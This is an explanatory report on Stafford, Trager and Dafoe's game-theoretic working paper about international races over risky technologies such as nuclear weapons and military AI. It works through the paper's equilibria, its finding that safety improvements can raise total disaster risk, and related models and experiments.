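# "Safety Not Guaranteed": Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of risky technology races

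## What the paper asks and how its game works

In a technology race, rivals compete to be first to master a technology that would give the winner an advantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, is a working paper about races between states over technologies that can ruin both sides if either one uses them badly. It uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. The authors ask when a state will deploy such a technology before learning how to make it safe, and when it will wait.

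"Safety Not Guaranteed" begins with the nuclear bomb. At a secret meeting of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller calculated that a bomb might ignite all the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air, which would have destroyed complex life on Earth. His calculations were flawed, but the worry lasted until the Trinity test of July 1945, which went ahead anyway. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe attribute part of the decision to build and use the bomb to American fear of a German one. That fear explains the start of the project better than it explains the test, which came two months after Germany surrendered.

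President Eisenhower made a different kind of choice during the Cold War. He gave American commanders in Europe advance authority to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, so that they could act without delay if they lost contact with Washington. He knew this made it more likely that someone down the chain of command would start a nuclear war by mistake. He had chosen a more effective but less safe way of deploying the same weapons. The authors call this kind of choice a safety-performance tradeoff.

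Stafford, Trager and Dafoe expect the same pressure in military uses of AI. A system that analyses intelligence data might wrongly identify an imminent attack and recommend striking first. They take the idea of a "break-in period" from Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who wrote on AI and nuclear war for the RAND Corporation in 2018. Errors are most likely in this period, just after AI makes a new military capability possible, and the danger should fall with experience. A state without rivals could wait for the period to pass, but one in a race may decide that it can't.

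The paper is best known for finding that making a technology safer can raise the total risk of disaster, and that a capable rival who is behind can be more dangerous than one who has caught up. Both results depend on the game's detailed assumptions.

### The standing of the paper

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, posted the paper. Dafoe founded GovAI and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's profile *Allan Dafoe*. In 2022 Stafford was a research scholar at GovAI and Trager taught political science at the University of California, Los Angeles. The authors presented the work at the 2021 meeting of the American Political Science Association and at several research centres. The posted file is dated November 2022 and has the subtitle *International Races for Risky Technologies*. GovAI's web page for *Safety Not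 Guaranteed* has the same abstract but a different subtitle, *International Strategic Dynamics of Risky Technology Races*.

The title page is marked "Preliminary" and includes a request not to cite the paper without permission, but other researchers do cite it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a study of competition between AI firms, describes it as a dynamic race in which waiting allows further learning, and still dates it 2022.

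No journal version seems to exist. GovAI's page lists no journal for the paper, and the publication list in CERIS's profile of Trager, *International governance of emerging technologies*, gives only a year for it, though it gives journals for many of his other articles. Dafoe leaves the paper out of his own list of selected work. There was probably an earlier version. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) cites a "Stafford et al. 2021" for the point that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability. If that was a draft of the same paper, the argument has since changed, because in the 2022 game each state knows exactly how far the other has got.

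The formal proofs are in supplemental appendices that the posted file does not include, and the authors support several of their broader claims with numerical computation instead of proof. Readers can therefore check the rules, the simpler cases and the arithmetic, but must take the general propositions partly on trust.

### One period of play

Two states play the game. Each has a knowledge level, K, from 1 to 3, which measures how well it understands the technology. Stafford and colleagues think similar reasoning would also apply to trained engineers, computer hardware and data.

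In each period, both states first observe both knowledge levels, so neither can bluff about its progress. They then simultaneously choose whether to wait or implement. Implementing means building a version of the technology and trying to use it to win a decisive advantage. For example, a state might mass-produce swarming autonomous drones and threaten its rival with them, or attack the rival's banks with a new cyberweapon. A state that implements also chooses a capability level, C, which measures how powerful its version is. C cannot exceed the state's knowledge level, so a state at level 1 has one version available and a state at level 2 has two. C = 0 means waiting.

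An attempt can end in victory or in a disaster that harms both states, such as an unintended nuclear war or terrorists obtaining a weapon of mass destruction. It can also fail without causing a disaster, because the weapon has a design flaw, the rival has a defence, or the leaders misjudge the rival's resolve. After such a failure, the race continues.

The chance of disaster depends on how close a state goes to the limit of its understanding. If it deploys the most powerful version it can, the chance is δ0, the full implementation risk. If it deploys one level below its maximum, the chance is δ1, the partial implementation risk, which is lower. The chance of failure depends only on the power of the version. It is σ1 for capability level 1 and σ2, which is smaller, for level 2. The remaining probability is the chance of victory. The percentages below use values from one of the paper's illustrations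 (δ1 = 0.05, σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05), with δ0 set at 0.2. They apply to a state whose rival is waiting.

| Knowledge level | Capability level | Disaster | Failure | Victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | δ0 = 20% | σ1 = 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | δ1 = 5% | σ1 = 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 2 | δ0 = 20% | σ2 = 5% | 75% |
| 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A state at level 2 can choose between a safer version and a more powerful one. The powerful version raises its chance of winning from 45% to 75% but quadruples its chance of causing a disaster. A state at level 1 can compete now only by accepting the higher risk for a 30% chance of winning.

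When both states implement in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if that attempt fails. If the two versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides who goes first. This rule gives states a second reason to be bold, because a quick victory also prevents any disaster the other side might have caused. With the numbers above, if a leader deploys its level 2 version, its rival gets a turn only one time in twenty. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe say that dropping the rule should not change the nature of their results, because a victory ends the race and so prevents later disasters in any case. This argument is reasonable, but it is not a proof.

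If nobody has won and no disaster has happened, each state below level 3 then gains a level with probability α, independently of the other. Suppose α is 0.25, one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. In 56% of such periods, neither state advances. In 19%, only the state behind advances, so it catches up, and in the other 25% the leader reaches level 3. Knowledge never falls, and because luck decides who advances, the state that starts behind can overtake the other.

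Level 3 represents full mastery, where a state can neither fail nor cause a disaster. A state alone at that level deploys a version that its rival cannot match, takes the first shot and wins for certain. If both states have reached it, each has an even chance of winning. The race ends without a disaster in either case, so all the danger comes from what states do before either reaches level 3.

This gives "safety" a narrow meaning. A state can act safely only by waiting or by deploying the weaker version. Neither state can spend money to lower δ0 or δ1, or move researchers from making the technology stronger to making it more reliable, as developers can in some other models of AI races. States learn at a fixed pace without spending anything. When Stafford and colleagues write about improving a technology's safety, they are comparing one race with another in which δ0 is lower from the start.

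### What the states want, and what the authors rule out

The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e stands for enmity and measures how bad it is to lose to this particular rival. In the authors' example, Britain, as an ally of the United States, would be unlikely to give up safety to catch up with an American weapons programme, while Russia, as an adversary, might. A disaster gives each state −1. A race that never ends has a payoff of −q, which is milder than losing, but this could happen only if a state mastered the technology and then never used it, so it does not affect the results.

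Enmity lies between 0 and 1, which means that both states would rather lose than share in a disaster. The authors present this as a limit on the scope of their analysis, which excludes governments that would prefer a shared disaster to a rival's victory. Payoffs also do not shrink with time, so a state's only reason to hurry is that its rival may finish first.

The model has two further restrictions. The sum σ1 + δ0 must be less than 1, so that even a state at level 1 has some chance of winning. And σ1 − σ2 must be greater than δ0 − δ1, so that the more powerful version is more likely to win. This means that the more powerful version must reduce the chance of failure by more than it raises the chance of disaster. In the example, it reduces the chance of failure by 45 percentage points and raises the chance of disaster by 15. If the inequality were reversed, a state at level 2 would have little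 reason to use the more powerful version.

Both states face the same values of e, α, δ and σ and differ only in what they know. This is a strong simplification for rivals such as the United States and China, since one may fear losing more than the other does.

### How the authors predict behaviour

Stafford and colleagues predict what the states will do by looking for an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing only its own plan. The paper uses a stricter version, Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which a plan may depend only on the two current knowledge levels, not on how the states reached them. Each plan must also be the best reply to the other from every position the race could reach.

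This choice excludes bargains that rely on threats of punishment. Two states cannot agree to hold back on the understanding that a single breach will set off an all-out race, because that threat requires them to remember the breach. Stafford and Trager (2022) note this limit of Markov-perfect equilibrium in a companion draft, *The IAEA Solution*. There they study a different game, in which states do respond to each other's past conduct, and find self-enforcing deals in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the state behind stays out of a dangerous line of research in return. *Safety Not Guaranteed* has no such deals, so a state holds back only when doing so is already in its interest.

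The authors also assume that neither state randomizes its choices and that both would act alike in the same position. A single plan (a, b, c) therefore describes both players. Here a is the capability level a state chooses when it leads, with knowledge level 2 to its rival's 1; b is its choice when it lags, with level 1 to its rival's 2; and c is its choice when the two are tied at level 2. The authors call the unequal position the gap state and the equal one the tie state. Under the plan (2, 1, 2), each state deploys the most powerful version it can. Under (1, 0, 1), the leader deploys its weaker version and the laggard waits, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. Under (0, 0, 0), both wait for mastery. There are eighteen such plans, and the task is to find which are equilibria for any given parameters.

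Sometimes the game has several equilibria. A state may be willing to hold back only if it expects its rival to do so, in which case both the cautious plan and the reckless one can be equilibria. The authors then study the equilibrium with the lowest overall disaster risk, which is the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster, not the risk of a single attempt. They choose it because dangers that appear even in the best case deserve attention. They accept that real rivals may not settle on the safest equilibrium, and they report that the best and worst equilibria differ most when the incentive to cut corners is moderate. Their risk figures are therefore lower bounds, and the risk between actual rivals, who may be stuck in a worse equilibrium, need not rise and fall with them.

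### When two tied states can afford to wait

Suppose, for example, that both states are at knowledge level 2 and plan to wait until one of them reaches level 3. Each is equally likely to get there first, and a coin toss decides the winner if they arrive together. Each state therefore wins half the time, and its expected payoff is −e/2. The speed of learning doesn't affect this payoff, because faster progress helps both states equally.

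Now let one state break ranks for a single period and deploy the weaker version. With probability δ1 it causes a disaster, worth −1. With probability σ1 the attempt fails and the race resumes, which is worth −e/2 as before. Otherwise it wins and gets 0. Its expected payoff is

−δ1 − σ1 · e/2.

Waiting is stable against this temptation if −e/2 is at least as good, and rearranging gives the condition

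e(1 − σ1) ≤ 2δ1.

The quantity 1 − σ1, which the authors call low-tech performance, is the chance that an attempt at capability level 1 ends the race, by victory or by disaster. The left side therefore grows when losing is worse and when the weaker version is more likely to end the race. The right side is the downside of an attempt, twice the risk of disaster. The factor of two arises because a state that waits already has an even chance of winning, so an attempt can save it only half of e on average.

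With δ1 = 0.05 and σ1 = 0.5, the condition holds when enmity (e) is at most 0.2. At e = 0.1, a state expects −0.05 from waiting and −0.075 from an attempt, so it waits. At e = 0.3, it expects −0.15 from waiting and −0.125 from an attempt, so it makes the attempt. It gains only 0.025 by doing so, while its rival's expected payoff drops from −0.15 to −0.26. The rival has the same reason to move first.

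The condition is necessary for waiting but not sufficient, because a state at level 2 could also deploy the powerful version. The same steps show that the state is not tempted to do so only if e(1 − σ2) ≤ 2δ0. Stafford and colleagues use the inequality with δ1 to separate races with no disaster risk from races with some, but only for cases in which δ0 is neither very low nor very high. An example with enmity of 0.15 and the other numbers unchanged shows why this qualification matters. If the powerful version carries an 8% risk of disaster, neither version is tempting enough to deploy and the two states wait for mastery. If engineers cut that risk to 6%, the powerful version becomes worth the gamble and the states stop waiting.

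## Why a safer technology can make the race more dangerous

In the last example, the race carries no risk of disaster while both states wait. The safety improvement leads both to deploy the powerful version, and the race then ends in disaster about 6% of the time.

If the states keep to their plans, lowering the full implementation risk (δ0) reduces the overall risk of disaster, because each attempt at the limit of their knowledge is less likely to cause one. But a lower δ0 also makes bolder plans more attractive. A state that was only just willing to hold back may now deploy a more powerful version, or deploy where it used to wait, and its rival may do the same. Stafford and colleagues show that these changes of plan can raise the overall risk by more than the safer technology lowers it.

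The change of plans is a form of risk compensation, taking more risk because an activity has become safer. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of safety measures in AI systems, gives the standard example: in 1975 Sam Peltzman linked seatbelt laws to more aggressive driving, which offset part of the belts' protection. Stafford and colleagues distinguish this from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm. A driver with generous insurance, for example, may be careless because the insurer pays for the crash. In this game, the safety improvement changes the chance of a disaster but not the loss a state suffers from one.

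Peltzman's drivers offset part of the safety benefit by taking more risks. Rival states can take so many more risks that the overall danger rises, as a numerical example with two states shows.

### How two tied states switch

Suppose that both states are at knowledge level 2, with enmity (e) at 0.3 and the same values as before for the weaker version: a 5% risk of disaster and a 50% chance of failure. Both plan to deploy that version. In any period the first attempt causes a disaster 5% of the time, and the second attempt, which takes place only if the first fails, adds another 2.5%. Allowing for periods in which both fail and the race goes on, it ends in disaster 8.7% of the time. Each state wins half of the other races, so its expected payoff is

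−0.087 − 0.913 × 0.15 ≈ −0.224.

If one state uses the powerful version for a single period, it goes first, and its attempt ends the race 95% of the time. Its expected payoff is about −(δ0 + 0.014), where the 0.014 accounts for what may happen after a failure. The state therefore gains by switching whenever δ0 is below 21%. Its rival has the same incentive, and when both use the powerful version, the overall disaster risk is about 1.05 × δ0. Cutting δ0 from 22% to 20% leads both states to switch, which raises the overall risk from 8.7% to 21%.

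This leaves both states worse off by their own standards, with each one's expected payoff falling from −0.224 to −0.33. A state with no rival could not lose from a safety improvement, because it could always keep to its old plan. Here, each state would like both to hold back, but neither can count on the other to do so.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) contains a much simpler game with the same pattern. Two players decide whether to let AI systems improve themselves, and the only parameter is the level of risk. At high risk, neither player wants to go ahead. At moderate risk, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each goes ahead although both would be better off if neither did. At low risk, going ahead benefits both. A modest safety improvement can therefore move the players from a situation where neither goes ahead into the dilemma, and a larger improvement is needed to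 reach the point where going ahead benefits both.

Stafford and colleagues generalise the case of the tied states in their Proposition 1. If the failure probability of the weaker version (σ1) is in an intermediate range and the partial implementation risk (δ1) is low enough, there is a threshold value of δ0. The minimum overall disaster risk rises with δ0 until the threshold, where it drops to a lower level and stays there however much further δ0 rises. In the example, the threshold is 21% and the lower level is 8.7%. The conditions on σ1 and δ1 are there partly to make the weaker version worth using. If it almost always failed, or was itself very dangerous, cautious states would wait instead.

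### The same effect when one state leads

The proof of Proposition 1 covers only the tie state. For the gap state, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe rely on numerical computation over a wide range of parameters. Their Figure 1 charts one such case, with the values used above and a 25% chance per period (α) that a state gains a level. The overall risks in this table are this report's own calculations from the paper's rules and do not appear in the paper.

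| Full implementation risk (δ0) | Leader | Laggard | Both, if they tie | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Powerful version | Deploys | Powerful version | 5.4% |
| 16% | Powerful version | Deploys | Powerful version | 17.1% |
| 18% | Weaker version | Waits | Powerful version | 9.4% |
| 22% | Waits | Waits | Weaker version | 3.7% |

Below a δ0 of about 17%, every state deploys the most powerful version it can. Above that, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard finds an attempt too risky and waits, and the leader deploys its weaker version. Stafford and colleagues put the next threshold at about 20%, although the model's rules give 21%, the same as in the tie. Above that threshold, neither state deploys anything unless the laggard catches up.

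How much safety work reduces the overall risk differs greatly between these ranges. When everyone deploys fully, cutting δ0 by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by slightly more than one point. When δ0 is between 17% and 21%, the same cut lowers the risk by only 0.14 points, because the powerful version is used only after a tie. Above 21%, it has no effect. Engineers who start at 18% would have to get δ0 below 9% to make the race safer than it was. If they start at 22%, no improvement is large enough, because δ0 cannot fall below δ1, which is 5% here, and even at 5% the overall risk is higher than at 22%.

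At the upper switch, the leader starts to wait because it expects tied states to act more cautiously, even though its own weaker version is no safer or more dangerous than before. If it waits, there is a 43% chance that its rival will draw level before it reaches mastery. Waiting is worth about −0.145 to the leader if tied states would use the powerful version, and −0.096 if they would use the weaker one. With these numbers, the leader prefers an immediate attempt only when waiting is worth less than −0.1, so the expected caution of tied states is just enough to make it wait.

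### The part played by enmity

Figure 2 repeats the exercise with enmity at 0.6. Losing is now worse, so states tolerate more danger before they hold back. By the same arithmetic, the overall risk peaks at about 33%, when δ0 is just over 30%, compared with a peak of about 18% at a δ0 of 17% when enmity is 0.3. With enmity at 0.6, the risk drops to 11% after the peak, and then to 8% once δ0 passes 34%. It does not fall as low as in the first case because the leader keeps deploying its weaker version however dangerous the powerful one becomes.

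The same safety improvement can therefore lower the risk for one pair of rivals and raise it for another. If δ0 falls from 25% to 20%, the more hostile pair's overall risk falls from 27% to 21%, because both states would have deployed fully anyway. The less hostile pair's risk rises from 3.7% to 9.7%. Safety advances are more likely to help when enmity is already high, because the rivals are holding back less to begin with and the advances have less restraint to undo.

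Stafford and colleagues find that the minimum overall disaster risk never falls as enmity rises, so their results are no reason to think hostility is useful. With δ0 at 25%, the minimum risk is zero when enmity is 0.2, 3.7% when it is 0.3 and 27% when it is 0.6. They describe the finding as quite robust but do not state it as a proposition. It is still the most consistent guidance in the paper, since changes in the other parameters can raise or lower the risk.

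### When to share safety research

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe draw advice from this for scientists, engineers and governments that might share safety research with a rival power. Their example is fully autonomous robotic weapons. They wrote in 2022 that the major military powers had not fielded these weapons for fear that a machine without human supervision might kill civilians or escalate a crisis by accident. Some experts expect such weapons to eventually make fewer errors than people. Before then, partial advances may persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough to use while substantial risks remain.

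Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that it is sometimes better to hold back incremental results until the research can substantially reduce the risk. They do not claim that sharing is generally harmful. If hostile states are already willing to deploy their most powerful weapons, making those weapons safer reduces the danger to everyone. The Cold War arguably fits that description. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) mentions shared safety technologies alongside the period's arms-control protocols, and both superpowers had long since deployed the weapons in question.

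This advice is usable only if someone knows where the thresholds are. In the example, the advice is to keep a small improvement secret if δ0 is 22% but to publish it if δ0 is 16%. Nobody can estimate the risk of an untested weapon that precisely, let alone a rival government's tolerance for that risk.

"Safety Not Guaranteed" also suggests making a less potent version safer, so that states use it in place of the riskier one. In the model, this helps in some cases. If δ1 falls from 5% to 2% in the example with enmity at 0.3, tied states keep to the weaker version until δ0 drops below 17%, instead of 21%. But the same improvement can backfire at lower enmity. With enmity at 0.1, two tied states wait for mastery when the weaker version carries a 5% risk, but deploy it when the risk is only 2%, which raises the overall disaster risk from zero to 3.5%.

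### How much depends on the model's construction

The risk jumps suddenly partly because the model is simple. A state at level 2 has only two versions to choose from, so to gain any performance it must go from a 5% risk of disaster to a risk of δ0. Tied states are identical, so both switch at the same value of δ0. If there were many versions in between, or if one state were more cautious than the other, the changes would come in smaller steps and the overall risk might rise less, or not at all.

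A switch from restraint to racing does not require discrete levels, however. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can develop at any speed, and they risk disaster when the more advanced one gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises steadily. If the risk beyond the threshold is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If the risk is high, the reverse holds, and in between the firms may do either. Lowering the risk beyond the threshold therefore favours racing, as in Stafford and colleagues' game. But making the threshold rise faster favours restraint, because a firm then gives up less growth by staying within it.

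The result also depends on Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's choice to study the safest equilibrium. In the tied example, if each state expects the other to use the powerful version, both will use it at every value of δ0 that the model allows. The overall risk is then about 1.05 × δ0, so every safety improvement lowers it. At a δ0 of 22%, the chance of disaster is 23% in this equilibrium and 8.7% in the safest one. Safer technology can increase the risk only in the safest equilibrium, so anyone who thinks that the states in a real race have already abandoned restraint has little reason to fear this effect.

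Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied a related question with Paolo Bova and Nicholas Emery-Xu in a 2022 working paper on the safety-performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying AI competition, turned this model into an interactive web app. The group introduces the app with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before. In the model, developers choose among combinations of safety and performance. The breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets companies build more capable and riskier systems to beat their rivals.

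According to Modeling Cooperation, risk compensation usually reduces the benefits of safety technology, and competition can sometimes cancel them entirely. In the model, total risk can rise only if the safety improvement extends to all levels of performance and the contest between developers has a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

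The exception to compensation occurs at what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, beyond which any further gain in performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary cannot trade extra safety for extra performance, so safety improvements always reduce risk. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be there. The left-hand side of the charts in "Safety Not Guaranteed" shows the same situation, because states that already deploy the most powerful version they understand have no more powerful version to switch to. A safety insight that also helped developers raise the boundary would bring back some compensation.

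Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds partial compensation in a model with a continuous choice of effort. Three AI companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making systems more capable. The baseline assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research becomes a quarter more productive and the companies do not react, that chance falls to 63%. In equilibrium, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the cases with more productive safety research than the baseline, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. The inputs are illustrative, but the contrast with the jumps in *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that a complete reversal needs more special conditions than partial compensation does.

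All of these models assume that competitors respond to the level of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development or a faster, better-paid unsafe kind that added to their own chance of a setback. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the unsafe option about equally often at 60% and at 90%, and their choices were more closely related to the rival's previous move than to the level of risk. The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, but this does not account for the result, because Stafford and colleagues report that Proposition 1 also holds when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Volunteers playing for small sums are a poor guide to how governments behave, but the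 experiment gives no sign that people become less cautious when a very large risk falls to a large one.

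## When a rival that is behind takes more risk than one that has caught up

The paper's other main result is about how the gap between the two states affects risk when the technology stays the same. Stafford and colleagues find that a hostile and capable state may take a large risk while it is behind and a much smaller one after it catches up. In some other models of AI races, by contrast, the danger is greatest when the rivals are level.

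Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare the situation to runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are level both have a good chance of winning honestly, so neither wants to risk being caught cheating. A runner who is far behind gives up. The runner most tempted to cheat is a little way behind, close enough to win by cheating but not otherwise.

### Why the laggard gambles

A laggard at knowledge level 1 can deploy only at the full implementation risk (δ0). If the laggard waits, the leader may win with its current technology or reach full mastery first.

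A state that catches up can compete more safely. At level 2 it can deploy what Stafford and colleagues describe as a more sophisticated design, which has the same capability as the old one but carries the lower risk δ1. Its chance of winning also rises to equal its rival's, so it has less reason to try something desperate.

A simple case shows when the laggard will gamble. Suppose that learning is so slow that neither state expects to advance, and that the leader keeps deploying its weaker version. Both states are then using capability level 1, so an attempt by either one ends the race with the same probability, 1 − σ1. Some attempt will eventually end the race, and the laggard wants it to be the one that hurts it less. Its own attempt has an expected cost of δ0, because a disaster costs 1 and a victory costs nothing. The leader's attempt costs the laggard δ1 for the risk of disaster, plus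 e times the chance that the leader wins. The laggard therefore gambles when

δ1 + e(1 − σ1 − δ1) > δ0.

The left side grows with enmity (e) and with low-tech performance (1 − σ1), so a more hostile laggard will gamble with a less effective weapon. But below a minimum level of either, when losing hardly matters or the weapon almost never works, the laggard waits however high the other is.

### Proposition 2

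Stafford and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 2. It requires a low enough partial implementation risk (δ1), an intermediate full implementation risk (δ0), and a rate of learning (α) that is either low enough or high enough. There is then a threshold τ, between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1, that separates three cases:

- If e(1 − σ1) is at most 2δ1, the minimum overall disaster risk is zero in both the gap state and the tie state.
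- If e(1 − σ1) is above 2δ1 but no higher than τ, both states of the race carry some risk, and the tie is riskier.
- If e(1 − σ1) is above τ, both carry some risk, and the gap is riskier.

The boundary at 2δ1 determines whether two tied states wait for mastery, and the laggard begins to gamble at the boundary τ. The value of δ0 must be intermediate, low enough to tempt a desperate laggard but high enough that tied states settle for the weaker version.

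Figure 3 of the paper maps these cases for δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01. The table holds low-tech performance, the figure's horizontal axis, at 0.14 and raises enmity. The risks are calculated here from the paper's rules, because the figure shows only which state of the race is safer.

| Enmity (e) | e(1 − σ1) | Leader | Laggard | Both, if they tie | Risk in the gap | Risk in the tie |
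|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | Waits | Waits | Wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | Weaker version | Waits | Weaker version | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.126 | Weaker version | Deploys | Weaker version | 40.7% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.5, the race is almost equally dangerous whether the laggard is behind or has caught up. Each attempt with the weaker version ends the race 14% of the time, and one in fourteen of those endings is a disaster, so it makes little difference whether one state or both are making such attempts. At 0.9, a laggard that is behind also makes attempts, with a version that ends the race 14% of the time too, but eleven in fourteen of those endings are disasters. Averaging the two states' attempts gives a chance of disaster of about 43%, which falls to 41% because one of them may learn more before the race ends.

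The laggard's attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and only a 3% chance of winning. A state would accept those odds only if losing were almost as bad as a disaster. If learning is too slow to matter, the condition above implies that the laggard takes the risk only when enmity is above 0.77. When α is 0.01, the threshold rises to about 0.79, because the laggard has a small chance of catching up if it waits. Once it has caught up, it can deploy an equally capable version with a 1% chance of disaster and a 13% chance of winning.

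The laggard gains little by gambling. At an enmity of 0.9, its expected payoff is −0.84, compared with −0.88 if it stayed out while behind. The leader's expected payoff falls from −0.09 to −0.51. With the laggard gambling, the leader wins 48% of the time, the laggard wins 11% of the time, and the race ends in disaster the other 41% of the time.

The example covers a narrow range of technologies. With these values, the model's restrictions keep low-tech performance between 0.11 and 0.15, and even at the top of that range the laggard waits unless enmity is above 0.7. Stafford and colleagues report numerical calculations across a wide range of other values, in which the tie is no riskier than the gap when enmity and low-tech performance are high enough. The pattern appears to hold unless δ0 is much higher than δ1 or the more powerful version performs too poorly.

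A tie can be safer for different reasons. If δ1 is high enough, tied states deploy nothing, so catching up removes the risk. If δ0 and δ1 are both low, states deploy their most powerful versions throughout the race. A tie can still be safer then, because someone is more likely to win or reach mastery before a disaster happens.

### Why the leader may act first

A laggard that takes more risk can also make the leader take more, because a more powerful version of the technology is more likely to end the race before the rival gets a turn. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the incentive for preventive attack in theories of deterrence, where a state attacks because it expects to be worse off later.

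This effect appears in the race from the previous section with δ0 at 16% and enmity at 0.3, where the leader's powerful version fails only one time in twenty. It does not appear in the Figure 3 example, where the leader uses its weaker version at both 0.5 and 0.9. The powerful version in that example fails three times in four, so it would be a poor way to stop the laggard.

If the leader in that race knew the laggard would wait, it would do best with its weaker version, which has an expected payoff of −0.11, compared with −0.17 for the powerful one. But the laggard is ready to deploy, and its attempt would carry a 16% chance of disaster and a 34% chance of defeat for the leader. That lowers the leader's expected payoff to −0.27 with the weaker version and −0.18 with the powerful one, so it uses the powerful one. The overall risk of disaster is 17%, compared with about 9% if the laggard stayed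 out. Nearly all of this risk comes from the leader's own first attempt, because the laggard rarely gets to deploy.

Catching up barely lowers the risk in this race, from 17.1% to 16.8%, because tied states would also use the powerful version. The large drop in the Figure 3 example depends on tied states not using it.

### How far the result extends

In one of the paper's three extensions of the game, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Proposition 2 still holds, because a laggard can still be desperate enough to endanger itself. The leader no longer needs to prevent its rival's disasters, but it still wants to win first.

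Another extension removes the assumption that full mastery is perfectly safe. A state at level 3 then faces the same choice between safety and performance as a state at level 2, and the leader can be two levels ahead without having won. When enmity and low-tech performance are both high, a two-level gap is more dangerous than a one-level gap or a tie. When either is low, the two-level gap is the safest of the three.

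With three states, the safest arrangement is one leader and two laggards when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie when both are high. For values in between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also suspect that adding competitors makes a close race more dangerous, because each state then has less hope of winning by waiting. The support for these extensions is in appendices that have not been posted, and for the three-player game it consists of numerical examples.

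All these versions leave out important features of real races, since they still assume that research has a fixed speed and no cost. If research were expensive enough, a state might deploy a dangerous technology just to stop paying for the race. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare, and say it is hard to find a historical case in which research alone imposed unsustainable costs.

The paper treats its assumption about how a race ends as more important. In the model, a laggard's attempt has the same chance of ending the race however far ahead the leader is, and a laggard never drops out because it has fallen too far behind. If laggards could drop out, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe would expect the most effort and corner-cutting around the point where a race stops being competitive. The result would then depend on how close a laggard was to dropping out.

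The game also has no penalty for a failed attempt. This matters in the Figure 3 example, where a laggard's attempt fails 86% of the time and it can try again. A real government that attacked its rival's banks and failed could expect retaliation. At an enmity of 0.9, a penalty for failure only one-fiftieth as bad as a disaster would be enough to make this laggard wait.

### An experiment on falling behind

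The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers some evidence on whether people take more risks when they are behind. In each round, the safe option moved a player forward one step and the unsafe option one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, but could lose everything if a setback followed.

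The results supported neither of the two main hypotheses the experimenters had registered in advance. One was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The other was that a person's appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice among gambles, would predict how they played.

The link between falling behind and unsafe choices comes from later, exploratory analysis, and it is weaker than the title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* suggests. Four of the six main regressions include a player's position in the race. Two of these estimate a single effect of position across all circumstances. Their results suggest that players who were ahead chose the unsafe option slightly more often, but neither estimate is significant at the 5% level. The other two let the effect depend on what both players did in the previous round. In these, players who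 were behind chose the unsafe option more often if both had just played safe. That result is significant when the regression includes the player's first move of the game (p = 0.048) but not when that move is left out (p = 0.113).

Position is also hard to separate from a player's usual habits, because unsafe choices move players forward faster, so those who prefer them tend to be in front. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the associations as causal.

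The experiment tests whether being behind in itself tempts players to take risks. It does not test Stafford and colleagues' explanation for why a state becomes more cautious after it catches up, because the unsafe option was no more dangerous for the player behind than for the player in front, and nobody learned to make it safer. A setback could happen only to a player who won or tied, so a player who stayed behind risked nothing. In the model, by contrast, a laggard's failed gamble can ruin both sides. The experimenters also did not vary how much players minded losing to their opponent, which decides whether the laggard gambles in the Figure 3 example.

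There is little more evidence from history. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Russia's emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons "may be an example" of a state that fears falling behind and adopts a riskier strategy, but Russia's case concerns its choice of weapons more than its understanding of a new technology.

### Closing or widening the gap

Stafford and colleagues consider what other countries could do if hostility grew between the United States and China and one of them led in some autonomous weapons technology. If the laggard were willing to gamble, other countries might make the world safer either by helping it catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gave up.

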